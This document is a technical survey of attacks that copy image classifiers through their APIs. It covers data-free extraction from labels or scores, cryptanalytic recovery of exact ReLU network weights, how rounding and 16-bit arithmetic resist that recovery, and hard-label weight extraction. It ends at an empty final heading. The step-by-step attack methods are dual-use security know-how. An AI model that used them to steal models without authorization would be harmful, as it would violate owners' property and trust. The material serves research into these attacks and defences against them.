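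The stronger of the two *ModelGuard* defences replaces each list of scores with a stock list that has the same top class. On CIFAR100, the best attack that the researchers ran against it reached 59.7%, slightly less than the 61.2% they got from labels alone. This result understates what an attacker could achieve, because the researchers averaged the stock lists. An attacker could instead read the top class off each list and average those labels, which would give the same 61.2%. The result therefore doesn't show that returning more information makes a model harder to copy.

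## Can an attacker copy a classifier from labels alone, without suitable data?

The attackers who copied bird and object classifiers had plenty of real photographs to send. But some models are valuable because their training data is hard to get, and an attacker may have nothing similar. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) measured how the choice of query data affects the accuracy of copies of a CIFAR10 classifier, which was itself 95.5% accurate. Queries from CIFAR100, a closely related set of photographs, gave a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Photographs of house numbers from SVHN gave 66.6% at best, and handwritten digits gave 37.2%.

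In data-free extraction, the attacker makes the images instead of collecting them. Random noise is the simplest choice and works on easy targets. Truong and colleagues used it to copy an SVHN classifier to 84% accuracy. On CIFAR10, however, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) reached only 10% accuracy with noise in *MAZE*, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

Both groups therefore trained a generator, a small network that turns random numbers into an image. Their attacks repeat four steps until the query budget runs out:

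1. The generator makes a batch of images.
2. The attacker sends them to the API and records the answers.
3. The surrogate trains on the images and answers.
4. The attacker adjusts the generator so that its next images make the surrogate and the target disagree more.

The fourth step matters because the surrogate learns little from images it already classifies as the target does. As the surrogate improves, the generator has to find new images that the two models classify differently.

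### Where the scores come in

The first three steps work with either labels or scores. But to adjust the generator, the attacker must know how a small change to an image would change the disagreement between the two models. The attacker can calculate the surrogate's part of this from its weights, but can't do the same for the target, whose weights are secret.

With scores, the attacker can estimate the missing part by finite differences. This means sending an image x, then sending it again with a small change, and comparing the answers. If L is the disagreement, u a random direction of length 1, ε the size of the step and d the number of values in the image, the estimated gradient is

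g = d · (L(x + εu) − L(x)) / ε · u

Both papers used a step of 0.001. Suppose the fox photograph from earlier gets a fox score of 0.6231, and the altered version gets 0.6229. The attacker learns that this change lowers the target's fox score. A label-only API returns "fox" both times. The label changes only if the step crosses a decision boundary, so for almost every image the target contributes nothing to the difference. The attacker is left with the change in the surrogate's output, which they could have calculated without any queries. Rounding scores to two decimals would probably hide most of these small changes too, although an attacker could take larger steps.

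The estimate doesn't have to be accurate. Averaging over several random directions improves it, but Truong and colleagues found that a single direction was enough. Their CIFAR10 copy reached 85% accuracy after 10 million queries when they used one direction, compared with 20 million when they used ten. When they reversed the estimate at random half the time, accuracy never rose above 20%. Training the generator mainly requires knowing whether a change increases or reduces the disagreement, and even that usually can't be determined from labels.

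Scores also helped Truong and colleagues train the surrogate. They measured disagreement by summing the differences between the two models' logits. To recover logits, they took the logarithm of each probability and subtracted the mean of the logarithms, which gives 1.42, 0.47, −0.40 and −1.49 for the fox photograph. Subtracting the mean works because the logits of the networks they tested average almost zero. The copy reached 88.1% accuracy with this correction and 73.2% with uncorrected log-probabilities. Top-k truncation would interfere with the correction because the mean depends on every class.

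### Replacing the target's gradient

An attacker who can't estimate the target's gradient can use a surrogate's gradient instead. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, trained two surrogates on the same answers and had the generator look for images on which they disagreed. If one surrogate says "fox" and the other says "dog", at least one of them must differ from the target. In terms of outputs, the triangle inequality gives

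|S₁(x) − S₂(x)| ≤ |S₁(x) − T(x)| + |S₂(x) − T(x)|

where S₁ and S₂ are the surrogates and T is the target. The left-hand side doesn't involve the target, so the attacker can calculate its gradient exactly and without queries. The weakness is that both surrogates can make the same mistake, and the generator then has no reason to make more images of that kind.

This method also saves queries. Truong and colleagues spent two of every seven queries on adjusting the generator, and Kariyappa and colleagues, who used ten directions, spent 1,408 of every 2,048. According to *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025), many later attacks switched to the surrogate's gradient because estimating the target's took too many queries. Besides reducing the number of queries, the switch removed those attacks' main reason for needing scores.

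### Starting from better images

Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, instead trained the generator to imitate 50,000 pictures they drew, showing overlapping triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles on plain backgrounds. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network, the discriminator, learned to tell these pictures from the generator's images while the generator learned to fool it.

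The generator also had to spread its images evenly over the classes. For each batch, the researchers calculated the surrogate's average confidence in each class, αⱼ, and trained the generator to reduce the sum of αⱼ ln αⱼ. With ten classes, the sum is 0 if the surrogate assigns every image to the same class with full confidence, and −2.30 if its average confidence is equal across classes. Balance matters more when the API returns only labels, because a label provides no information about the classes that the generator misses.

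Neither goal involves the target, so all the queries go towards training surrogates. In tests on a smaller target, the copy's accuracy fell from 67% to 57% when the researchers stopped updating the discriminator. The balancing goal raised accuracy by about six points.

Anyone can generate pictures of drawn shapes with a short script, so it makes little practical difference whether an attack that starts from them is truly data-free. Beetham and colleagues objected that it isn't. An attacker can also use real photographs instead of shapes, even if they show none of the target's classes. Sanyal and colleagues used 40 categories from CIFAR100, including furniture, trees and food containers, to copy a classifier that recognizes animals and vehicles.

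### Measuring distance to the boundary

A third approach uses many labels to reconstruct something like the missing scores. As with logistic regression, an image's distance from the decision boundary indicates how confident the target is. *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model* (Wang, 2021) measures a separate distance for each competing class. The method uses binary search to find a point where the label changes, then moves along the boundary towards the original image until the distance stops shrinking.

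Classes with nearby boundaries get higher scores. A competing class whose boundary is at distance r gets a logit of (1/r)/R², where R is the sum of 1/r over all the competing classes, and the top class gets 1/R. Suppose a fox image is at a distance of 2 from the boundary with dog, 4 from cat and 8 from horse. R is then 0.875, and the logits are 1.14 for fox, 0.65 for dog, 0.33 for cat and 0.16 for horse. At the temperature of 0.3 that Wang used, the softmax turns these into scores of 0.77, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.03.

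When Wang had the target's training images, students trained on these reconstructed scores did about as well as students trained on real ones (78.3% and 77.8% accuracy on CIFAR10). Without training images, Wang started from noise and repeatedly moved each image away from the decision boundary, assuming that training images lie further from it than noise does. The resulting copy reached 59.5% accuracy. Copies trained on plain noise reached 13.5% with labels and 14.8% with scores, so in this test the choice of images mattered far more than access to scores.

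The difficulty is the number of queries. Wang generated 80,000 images and allowed 5,000 queries to measure each image's distances. That would come to 400 million queries, not counting those used to produce the images. Sanyal and colleagues put the total at 4 billion.

*Black-Box Dissector* (2021) describes a more efficient way to get information about a second class. The attacker covers the part of the image that most influences the surrogate's prediction, then queries the target for another label. If the first label was one bird species, the second may be another species to which the target had also assigned a high probability. This attack isn't data-free because it uses 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

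### How accurate the copies are

The table lists the main results. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes.

| Attack | API returns | Attacker's images | Target (accuracy) | Queries | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kariyappa and colleagues | Scores | None | CIFAR10 (92.3%) | 30 million | 89.9% |
| Kariyappa and colleagues | Scores | None | GTSRB (97.4%) | 30 million | 88.3% |
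| Truong and colleagues | Scores | None | CIFAR10 (95.5%) | 20 million | 88.1% |
| Truong and colleagues | Scores | None | SVHN (96.2%) | 2 million | 95.2% |
| Wang | Labels | None | CIFAR10 (79.3%) | 4 billion | 59.5% |
| Sanyal and colleagues | Labels | Drawn shapes | CIFAR10 (95.6%) | 8 million | 84.5% |
| Sanyal and colleagues | Labels | Unrelated CIFAR100 photographs | CIFAR10 (95.6%) | 8 million | 92.1% |
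| Sanyal and colleagues | Labels | Drawn shapes | CIFAR100 (78.5%) | 10 million | 43.6% |
| Sanyal and colleagues | Labels | CIFAR10 photographs | CIFAR100 (78.5%) | 10 million | 72.8% |
| *Black-Box Dissector* | Labels | ImageNet photographs | Four data sets (77.1% to 96.5%) | Up to 30,000 | 43.0% to 90.6% |

An attacker can therefore copy a ten-class image classifier from labels alone, with no suitable photographs. Using 8 million labels, Sanyal and colleagues came within four points of the accuracy that Truong and colleagues got from 20 million sets of scores. That gap understates the advantage of scores, because the later attack also had a better generator. When Sanyal and colleagues ran their own attack with scores and 20 million queries, the copy's accuracy on CIFAR10 rose from 84.5% to 91.2%.

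Beetham and colleagues compared scores and labels more fairly by running several attacks with each on the same budget. The last two columns show the best result from these attacks on each target.

| Target | Classes | Queries | Target's accuracy | Truong attack, scores | Truong attack, labels | Best, scores | Best, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 2 million | 99.7% | 99.2% | 97.9% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
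| SVHN | 10 | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.3% | 93.9% | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 2 million | 97.2% | 96.4% | 85.7% | 96.4% | 93.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 2 million | 93.8% | 85.2% | 48.9% | 91.2% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% | 68.4% | 91.3% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 20 million | 78.0% | 26.5% | 6.9% | 51.0% | 36.4% |

The attack that relies on finite differences loses the most when the scores are hidden, dropping 36 points on clothing and 20 on CIFAR10. The best attacks lose less than half a point on the two digit sets, 3 points on traffic signs, 6 on CIFAR10, 11 on clothing and 15 on CIFAR100. The number of classes again doesn't fully explain the pattern, since the traffic signs have four times as many classes as the clothing but show a smaller loss.

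These figures depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned each attack. When Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce the *MAZE* attack on CIFAR10, they got 45.6% instead of about 90%. Beetham and colleagues got 79.6% from the attack by Sanyal and colleagues, several points below the published results. Truong and colleagues also didn't count the queries they used for tuning in their query budgets. A real attacker's failed runs would use up queries too, and an attacker without any real images would struggle to tell which copy was best.

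### What the queries cost

Because current prices vary, these estimates assume $1 per 1,000 requests, the low end of the range for image services in 2018, and a tenth of a second per answer. The CIFAR10 attack by Sanyal and colleagues used 8.1 million queries, including 100,000 to get started. That would cost $8,100 and take a little over nine days if the attacker sent one request at a time, though parallel requests would shorten this. Training took about five hours on one graphics card. At the same rates, Wang's 4 billion queries would cost $4 million and take almost 13 years. The 30,000 queries in *Black-Box Dissector* would cost $30 and take 50 minutes.

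Paying $8,100 for a copy of a CIFAR10 classifier is poor value. The attack sends 160 times as many images as the CIFAR10 training set contains, and someone with ordinary photographs could do better for much less. Data-free extraction makes sense only when suitable images are unavailable, and even a few real ones help a great deal. With 100 examples from the target's training data, Kariyappa and colleagues needed between 2 and 24 times fewer queries, though their attacker could see scores.

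Some later attacks save queries by choosing which images to send. *CaBaGe* (2024) describes one, IDEAL, that sends only the generated images the surrogate is most confident about. Others start with an image generator already trained on a large collection of pictures, so the attacker doesn't waste queries while a new generator learns to produce meaningful images. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) uses this approach when the attacker has few queries and sees only hard labels.

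Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, used such a generator to copy an SVHN classifier and reached 52.1% agreement after 2,000 queries, over 16% better than GAN-based attacks. At the prices above, those queries would cost $2. That agreement is still far below the 95% that other attacks reached with 2 million queries. They also tested a defence that detects patterns in the queries over time, which cut the attack's success to 21.6%.

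### Larger images and more classes

All the data-free results in the tables come from images of 28 × 28 or 32 × 32 pixels. Image classifiers commonly take colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, which contain 150,528 numbers, compared with 3,072 in a 32 × 32 colour image, so the generator would have to search a far larger space. Wang tested higher-resolution photographs of 102 kinds of flower, but only with the training images available. Wang considered data-free copying hard on large data sets because generating the images takes so much computation.

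Copying a classifier from labels alone is already difficult with 100 classes. On CIFAR100, the best published copy made with labels and drawn shapes was right on 43.6% of test images, compared with 78.5% for the target. A generator that looks for disagreement may not cover all 100 classes, and the surrogate can't learn a class whose label it never receives. Replacing the shapes with CIFAR10 photographs raised the accuracy to 72.8%, so the shapes accounted for much of the gap. Beetham and colleagues did not consider data-free attacks an immediate concern, because the methods were "very limited" in scaling to more valuable problems.

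An attacker who wants to fool the target may not need such an accurate copy. Beetham and colleagues used their CIFAR10 copies to calculate small changes to images, of at most 3 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, and tested the altered images on the target. The attack succeeded 91% of the time with the best copy made from scores and 73% with the best copy made from labels. It succeeded 55% of the time with a substitute model trained on the target's own training data, without any queries. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) describes how an attacker can copy a target that resists such changes and get a copy that resists them too, again from labels alone and without natural images.

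## How precise must outputs be for an attacker to compute a network's exact weights?

A surrogate trained on a deep classifier's answers imitates the target but doesn't have the same weights. If the target is a ReLU network and the API returns precise numbers, an attacker can compute the target's weights, up to rescaling and reordering of neurons that leaves the outputs unchanged.

An attacker can compute the exact weights because the network is piecewise linear. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, called its bias, and switches on when the sum is positive. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's slope is constant. When the input crosses the boundary where one unit's sum is zero, that unit's contribution appears or disappears, and the slope jumps.

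Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2) + 0.5

The attacker can choose x₁ and x₂ and see the output, but doesn't know the numbers in the formula. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, described how to find them. For the first unit, the steps are:

1. Find a switching point. The slope along x₁ is −1 at (0, 0) and 5 at (1, 0), so a unit switches somewhere in between. The outputs at the two ends are −1.5 and 0.5. Straight lines through them with those slopes meet at x₁ = 0.5, where both have the value −2. A query at (0.5, 0) does return −2, which suggests that only one unit switches on this stretch. Otherwise the attacker would halve the stretch and try again, as in a binary search.
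2. Measure the jump in slope along each input. At (0.5, 0), the slope along x₁ jumps from −1 to 5 and the slope along x₂ from 1 to 4. The jumps of 6 and 3 both contain the unit's outgoing weight, which cancels in their ratio, so the incoming weights are in the ratio 2 : 1.
3. Calculate the bias. The unit's sum is zero at (0.5, 0), so weights of 2 and 1 require a bias of −1.
4. Find the sign. A unit with weights of −2 and −1 and a bias of 1 has the same boundary but is on when the real unit is off. To tell them apart, the attacker changes x₁ and x₂ by equal amounts, which leaves the other unit's sum unchanged. The output is −1.1 at (0.6, 0.1) but still −2 at (0.4, −0.1), so the unit is off on the lower side and its weights are positive.
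5. Repeat this for the other unit, then find the outgoing weights and the final constant by solving linear equations.

### Deeper and larger networks

Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate the second layer's inputs and attack that layer next. Carlini and colleagues call this peeling off a layer. The attacker can't set the second layer's inputs one at a time, so they move the original input in many directions, calculate how the first layer's outputs change, and solve linear equations for the weights. For any given input, about half of the first layer's units are off, and the attacker can't learn the weights attached to them from that input. They recover these weights by combining results from several switching points of the same second-layer unit.

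The attacker also has to work out which layer a switching point belongs to. The boundary of a first-layer unit is flat, so every point on it gives the same weight ratios. The boundaries of deeper units bend where they meet those of earlier units, so the ratios measured along them differ from point to point. The attacker therefore keeps the ratios that recur as those of first-layer units.

The table gives some of the results. A 784-128-1 network has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and one output.

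| Network | Parameters | Queries | Largest output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3 million (2^21.5) | 4 × 10⁻⁸ (about 2⁻²⁵) |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 (2^18.5) | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 (2^17.8) | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The attack on the largest network, a digit recognizer trained on MNIST, took less than an hour and would cost about $3,000 at $1 per 1,000 requests. An earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues used 1.2 million queries on a network of the same size, but the output of the copy it produced could be wrong by as much as 34.

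The sign test in step 4 works only if the layer has no more units than inputs. For wider layers, Carlini and colleagues tried all 2ⁿ combinations of signs for n units, which isn't feasible beyond a few tens of units.

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a way to determine each sign separately. Starting at one of a unit's switching points, the attacker makes a small change to the input that moves that unit's sum much more than the other units' sums, then tries the opposite change from the same point. The unit passes on only the change that turns it on, so the output usually moves more for that change. The other units' effects on the output can obscure this difference, but combining the evidence from 200 points gave the correct sign everywhere except in the last hidden layer, which needed a separate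 method. The running time grows polynomially with the number of units, whereas trying every combination of signs takes exponential time.

They tested this on a CIFAR10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. Finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. That time excludes recovering the weight ratios, for which the attack still relies on the 2020 method. According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), later researchers who combined the two methods found that recovering the ratios was the main bottleneck in running time.

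### Where precision matters

If each output can be off by e and the inputs are a distance h apart, the measured slope can be off by 2e/h. A small h makes it unlikely that a unit switches on or off between the two inputs, but it also magnifies the error. With 64-bit arithmetic, e is around 10⁻¹⁶ for an output near 1, so an h of one millionth can still give a very accurate slope.

Errors build up from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues at first recovered first-layer weights to within about 10⁻⁶, but the error grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second layer, which can be enough to make the third unrecoverable. They added a refinement step in which the attacker uses a rough copy of the network to predict where a unit switches on or off, searches nearby for the actual point, and corrects the weights to fit. This reduced a layer's relative error from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

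An API that rounds its outputs makes e much larger. In the two-unit example, an attacker who takes steps of a millionth and sees only four decimals would nearly always calculate a slope of 0 instead of 5. Occasionally the two outputs would fall on opposite sides of a rounding threshold, and the attacker would calculate a slope of 100.

### A test of output rounding

*Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a spring 2026 MIT course project by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, measured how much rounding the attack can tolerate. The project was not peer-reviewed, and its networks were tiny, with at most about 3,300 parameters, and trained briefly on random data.

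The networks ran in full 64-bit precision, and only the final output was rounded, to the nearest multiple of s = 2^(1−N), where N is the number of bits. Outputs between −1 and 1 can therefore take about 2^N values. The students first ran the original attack on three small networks, each trained from three random starts. It succeeded in 8 of 9 runs at 64 bits and in none at 32 bits or fewer.

Rounding to 32 bits changes the output by only about one part in ten billion. The students described this as smaller than the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, but it is several orders of magnitude larger. Few customers would notice the change, but it matters to the attacker because the original attack uses such small steps. According to Noman and colleagues, the attack checks whether the network is linear along a line by looking for deviations of about 10⁻⁸, then measures slopes with steps of about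 10⁻⁶. A jump in slope of 1 therefore produces an output difference of 10⁻⁶, and measuring that jump to five digits requires outputs accurate to 10⁻¹¹.

At 32 bits, s is 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The attacker combines four outputs to measure each jump, so rounding can shift the result by up to 0.001. That is 100 times the tolerance of 10⁻⁵ that the original attack uses to match measurements of the same unit, which may explain why it failed so completely.

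### Taking wider steps

Noman and colleagues then designed an attack for rounded outputs. Their attacker queries two points at a distance R on either side of x and counts how many rounding levels apart the outputs are. If the outputs are k₁ · s and k₂ · s, the estimated slope is

(k₂ − k₁) · s / (2R)

Rounding to levels spaced s apart changes each output by at most s/2, so the difference between two rounded outputs is within s of the true difference. Dividing this difference by 2R, the distance between the two points, gives the slope with an error of at most s/(2R), provided no unit switches between the points. If the rounded outputs are 64 levels apart, the estimated slope is 64s/(2R), so the error is at most 1/64 of the estimate, or about 1.6%.

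To measure a slope, the attacker compares the outputs at two points. The attacker widens the gap between the points until the outputs differ by at least 64 levels, and narrows it if the output at the midpoint shows that a unit has switched. If the outputs can't differ by 64 levels without a unit switching, the attacker accepts as few as four, where the error in the slope can reach 25%. The attacker measures slopes at many points along random lines, collects around 200 jumps in slope, and groups those that point in the same direction. Each group gives the ratios between one unit's weights.

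The table combines the results. The students ran the wide-step attack on two networks with one hidden layer, 20-10-1 and 40-20-1, three times each.

| Bits | Rounding step s | Average relative change to outputs | Original attack | Wide-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10⁻¹⁹ | Practically none | 8 of 9 | – |
| 32 | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 24 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | – | – | 6 of 6 |
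| 20 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | – | – | 6 of 6 |
| 18 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | – | – | 5 of 6 |
| 16 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

The wide-step attack worked from about 18 bits up and mostly failed at 16. For comparison, BigML's five decimals in 2016 correspond to between 17 and 18 bits. The attack failed at 16 bits because it had to move farther to cross the same number of levels, which made a unit much more likely to switch along the way. If the slope in some direction is 0.01, crossing 64 levels takes a distance of 0.000003 at 32 bits but about 0.2 at 16 bits. More queries didn't help. On a larger network, 80-40-1, the attack used 7.7 million queries at 32 bits and 31.5 million at 16, where it still failed.

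The success rates overstate the wide-step attack's strength because the students used a very lenient standard, counting a copy as useful if its average error was less than half the average size of the output. The best copies had errors of around 0.01% at 32 bits, and under 10% at 20 bits. Even 0.01% is far from the original attack's accuracy, so rounding to 32 bits did prevent functional equivalence in these tests. It also increased the number of queries needed. The attack on the 80-40-1 network at 32 bits took about 2,300 queries per parameter, compared with about 30 for the MNIST network in 2020.

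The results also don't show that 16 bits is safe. In a single run on a network with two hidden layers, the copy's error was about 12% at 16 bits and 11% at 8 bits, although the students recommend 8 bits as safe. The threshold depends on how steep the network is and how far apart its boundaries are, so it could differ for a production model.

Noman and colleagues also tried rounding the weights instead of the outputs (weight quantization). The original attack remained nearly perfect with 16-bit weights and broke down only at 8 bits. A network with rounded weights is still piecewise linear, so the attacker can measure its slopes and recover the rounded weights, which are the ones the provider actually uses. Rounding the outputs, by contrast, turns the function into a staircase, so slopes measured over small distances are almost always zero.

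Random noise would also defeat an attack that uses small steps. Carlini and colleagues expected that adding noise to the computation, or returning only labels, would easily break their attack, though label-only attacks now exist. An attacker can average out independent noise by repeating a query, but dividing the noise by ten takes a hundred times as many queries. Reducing noise from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹¹ would take 10¹⁴ repetitions. An attacker using wide steps can tolerate far more noise, so the protection again depends on how wide a step fits between the network's boundaries.

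### Networks that run in 16-bit arithmetic

In the MIT project, the network's own calculations were always precise. Many real networks use arithmetic that keeps fewer digits in each intermediate result, about seven significant digits in 32-bit and three in 16-bit. The preprint *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) tested how this lower precision affects the step that recovers a unit's weights and bias. The tests used networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 units, and gave every method the same estimated switching point.

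The table shows their results for networks trained on MNIST. The error is the largest error in any of the unit's weights or its bias, after scaling the weight vector to length 1. The pooled method combines the jumps in all the network's outputs.

| Arithmetic | Usable switching points | Error, 2020 method | Error, pooled method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 99% | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 32-bit | 97% | 0.004 | 0.0008 |
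| 16-bit | 1.1% | 0.22 | 0.22 |

With 16-bit arithmetic, nearly all the switching points were unusable. At the few usable ones, the 2020 method typically got the direction of the weights wrong by more than 40 degrees. The experiment covered only one step of the attack, but later steps would have to start from these estimates. The results suggest that running a network in 16-bit arithmetic protects its weights much better than only storing the weights in 16 bits.

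The pooled method needs the API to return several outputs. When a unit switches, the slopes of all the outputs jump in proportion to the same incoming weights, so each output provides another measurement of them. In 32-bit arithmetic, combining the outputs made the estimated direction of the weights 13 to 18 times more accurate, by the researchers' measure, than using a single output from the same queries. Top-k truncation could therefore make this attack less accurate, even if the remaining scores are precise.

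Wide steps worked less well here than in the MIT project. In 32-bit arithmetic, the check for whether a unit had switched was unreliable, and about half of the intervals it accepted crossed a boundary. Abad and colleagues consider this check the main weakness, so a better one might make wide steps useful again.

### What else the attack requires

The 2020 attack assumes that the attacker knows the number of layers and units. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement for fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The attacker guesses how many units a layer has, starting at one, and tests the guess by continuing the attack. If the guess is too high by three, for example, the weights recovered for the next layer end in three zeros.

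Researchers recovered the architecture and weights of a 784-64-64-10 network with 8 to 14 million queries, in 44 minutes to two and a half hours. Keeping the architecture secret may therefore slow an attacker down without protecting the weights, at least for networks of this kind. The attack still needs raw outputs, and in some tests on smaller networks the researchers gave the attacker the correct signs.

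Confidence scores can replace logits in some of these attacks. Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that the sudden changes in slope remain visible after the softmax. An attacker can also convert the scores into logit differences, which are piecewise linear again, but only if the scores are precise.

The attacker must also be able to change the input by tiny amounts. An image service that accepts only 8-bit files allows 256 brightness levels per colour, so the smallest change is about 0.004 of the full range, thousands of times larger than the original attack's steps of about a millionth. An API that takes text has no continuous input.

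Whether the attack works also depends on the type of network. The switching points exist because ReLU has a sharp bend, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues say their attack doesn't work on smooth functions such as the sigmoid. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends the approach to a variant of ReLU that lets negative inputs through with a different slope. The 2026 paper on GLU blocks extends it to a component of many language models, but only when the attacker can query that component in isolation.

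Researchers disagree about whether attacks that compute exact weights work on convolutional networks, the usual choice for images. Canales-Martínez and colleagues argue that their attack applies unchanged because a convolution is a special case of a fully connected layer. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) disputes this for its own test models, which are larger, have layers wider than their inputs and run in 16-bit arithmetic. The argument by Canales-Martínez and colleagues is mathematically sound, but it assumes precise outputs and doesn't show that the attack is practical on large models. Experiments by Abad and colleagues support the objection about 16-bit arithmetic, although they tested only very small networks.

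## Can exact weights be computed from labels alone?

Attacks that use numerical outputs fail when those outputs are too coarse, but an attacker who can choose inputs freely can get precise information even from labels, the coarsest outputs. If one input gets the label "fox" and another gets "dog", the label changes somewhere on the line between them, and a binary search of forty queries locates the change to within a trillionth of the distance between the two inputs. Rounding the output doesn't prevent this, because the precision comes from the input.

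The decision boundary of a ReLU network is flat except where a unit switches on or off, and there it usually bends. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes how to calculate the weights from these bends.

### From bends to weights

The attacker collects bends in four steps:

1. Bisect between two inputs with different labels to find a point on the boundary.
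2. Move away in a random direction and bisect again to find a second boundary point.
3. Follow the straight line through the two points. Where the line leaves the boundary, the boundary has bent, so a unit has switched.
4. Measure which way the boundary faces on each side of the bend. This direction, perpendicular to the boundary, is called its normal. The attacker takes a small step along one input, then bisects along another input to get back to the boundary. The two distances give the ratio between two components of the normal. Repeating this for the other inputs gives the whole normal except its length.

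With three inputs, the boundary is a surface that bends along creases, like a folded sheet of paper. A first-layer unit turns on or off at a plane, and its crease lies in that plane. One crease isn't enough to find the plane, because the plane could be at any angle around that crease. A second crease from elsewhere on the same plane determines the angle.

Suppose a first-layer unit adds up 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1, and the attacker finds two of its creases.

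| | Normal on one side | Normal on the other side | Direction of the crease |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crease | (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, −1) | (1, −1, 1) |
| Second crease | (1, 0, 0) | (3, 1, −1) | (0, 1, 1) |

Each crease lies in both of the flat pieces that meet there, so it is perpendicular to both normals. The only direction perpendicular to both creases is (2, 1, −1) or its reverse, so the weights are in the ratio 2 : 1 : −1. Any point on a crease then gives the bias. For example, with weights 2, 1 and −1, the weighted inputs at (1, 0, 1) add up to 1, so the bias must be −1.

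With numerical outputs, one crease would have been enough. The attacker would have measured slopes of (1, 1, 0) and (3, 2, −1) and subtracted the first from the second to get (2, 1, −1). Labels don't reveal the lengths of the normals, so the attacker can't tell (3, 2, −1) from (6, 4, −2) and can't rely on subtraction to get (2, 1, −1).

The attacker must also know which creases belong to the same unit. Two random lines in space rarely lie in the same plane, so when two creases do, they probably come from one unit. The same test works with thousands of inputs. For deeper layers, the attacker computes how the layers already recovered transform each crease, then applies the test to the results. As in the attacks on numerical outputs, the attacker can't use a bend to learn the weights attached to units that are off at that point, so they must combine several bends.

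### Finding the signs

The attacker still doesn't know whether the unit has weights of (2, 1, −1) and a bias of −1, or the same numbers with their signs reversed. If the attacker can see numerical outputs, they can compare how much the output changes on each side of the bend, since it usually changes more on the side where the unit is on. Carlini and colleagues compared distances instead. From the bend, the attacker moves along the decision boundary in both directions until a unit in a later layer causes another bend. On the side where the target unit is on, its output changes too, so the later units' sums tend to change faster and one of them tends to switch sooner. The shorter distance therefore suggests the side where the target unit is on.

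In their experiments, the sums changed about 1.2 times as fast on the active side, so a test at a single bend can easily give the wrong answer. The attacker repeats the test at many bends and takes the majority result. Reaching 99% confidence takes about 100 bends if the test is right at 65% of them, and about 1,000 if it is right at only 55%.

### From four units to 832

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* introduced the first attack of this kind in 2024. It applies to networks with a single output, where the label shows only whether that output is above zero. The attack took several hours on one processor core for networks with up to 100,000 parameters. According to Carlini and colleagues, though, none of these networks had more than four hidden units, which would mean that almost all the parameters were weights on the inputs.

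The attack can't handle much larger networks because it tries every combination of signs. For n units in k hidden layers, the paper estimates that the computation is proportional to n · 2^(n² + n + k). With two hidden layers, this is 2²⁴, or about 17 million, for four units and 2⁷⁷ for eight. Carlini and colleagues describe the attack's number of queries as polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, but the paper's own estimate of the number of queries doubles with each added unit.

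Testing each unit's sign separately avoids searching through combinations of signs. Carlini and colleagues argued that their attack needs only polynomial time and polynomially many queries. They tested it on a CIFAR10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, 935,370 parameters and four hidden layers, the first three with 256 units each and the last with 64. Recovering the weight ratios, usually to 18 or more bits of precision, took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with graphics processors. Finding the signs took another 8.5 hours, and they were correct for all 832 hidden units, although 13 units needed a second run.

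These results confirm that each step of the method works, but the researchers did not copy the network through an API. They calculated the boundary's normals from the network's actual weights instead of by bisection. When they attacked a layer, they assumed they had recovered all the earlier layers perfectly. They also left out the time it takes to sort the bends by unit. A simple method would have taken weeks because it compares about a million bends with one another. They left a complete attack using only labels to future work.

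### Is the cost really polynomial?

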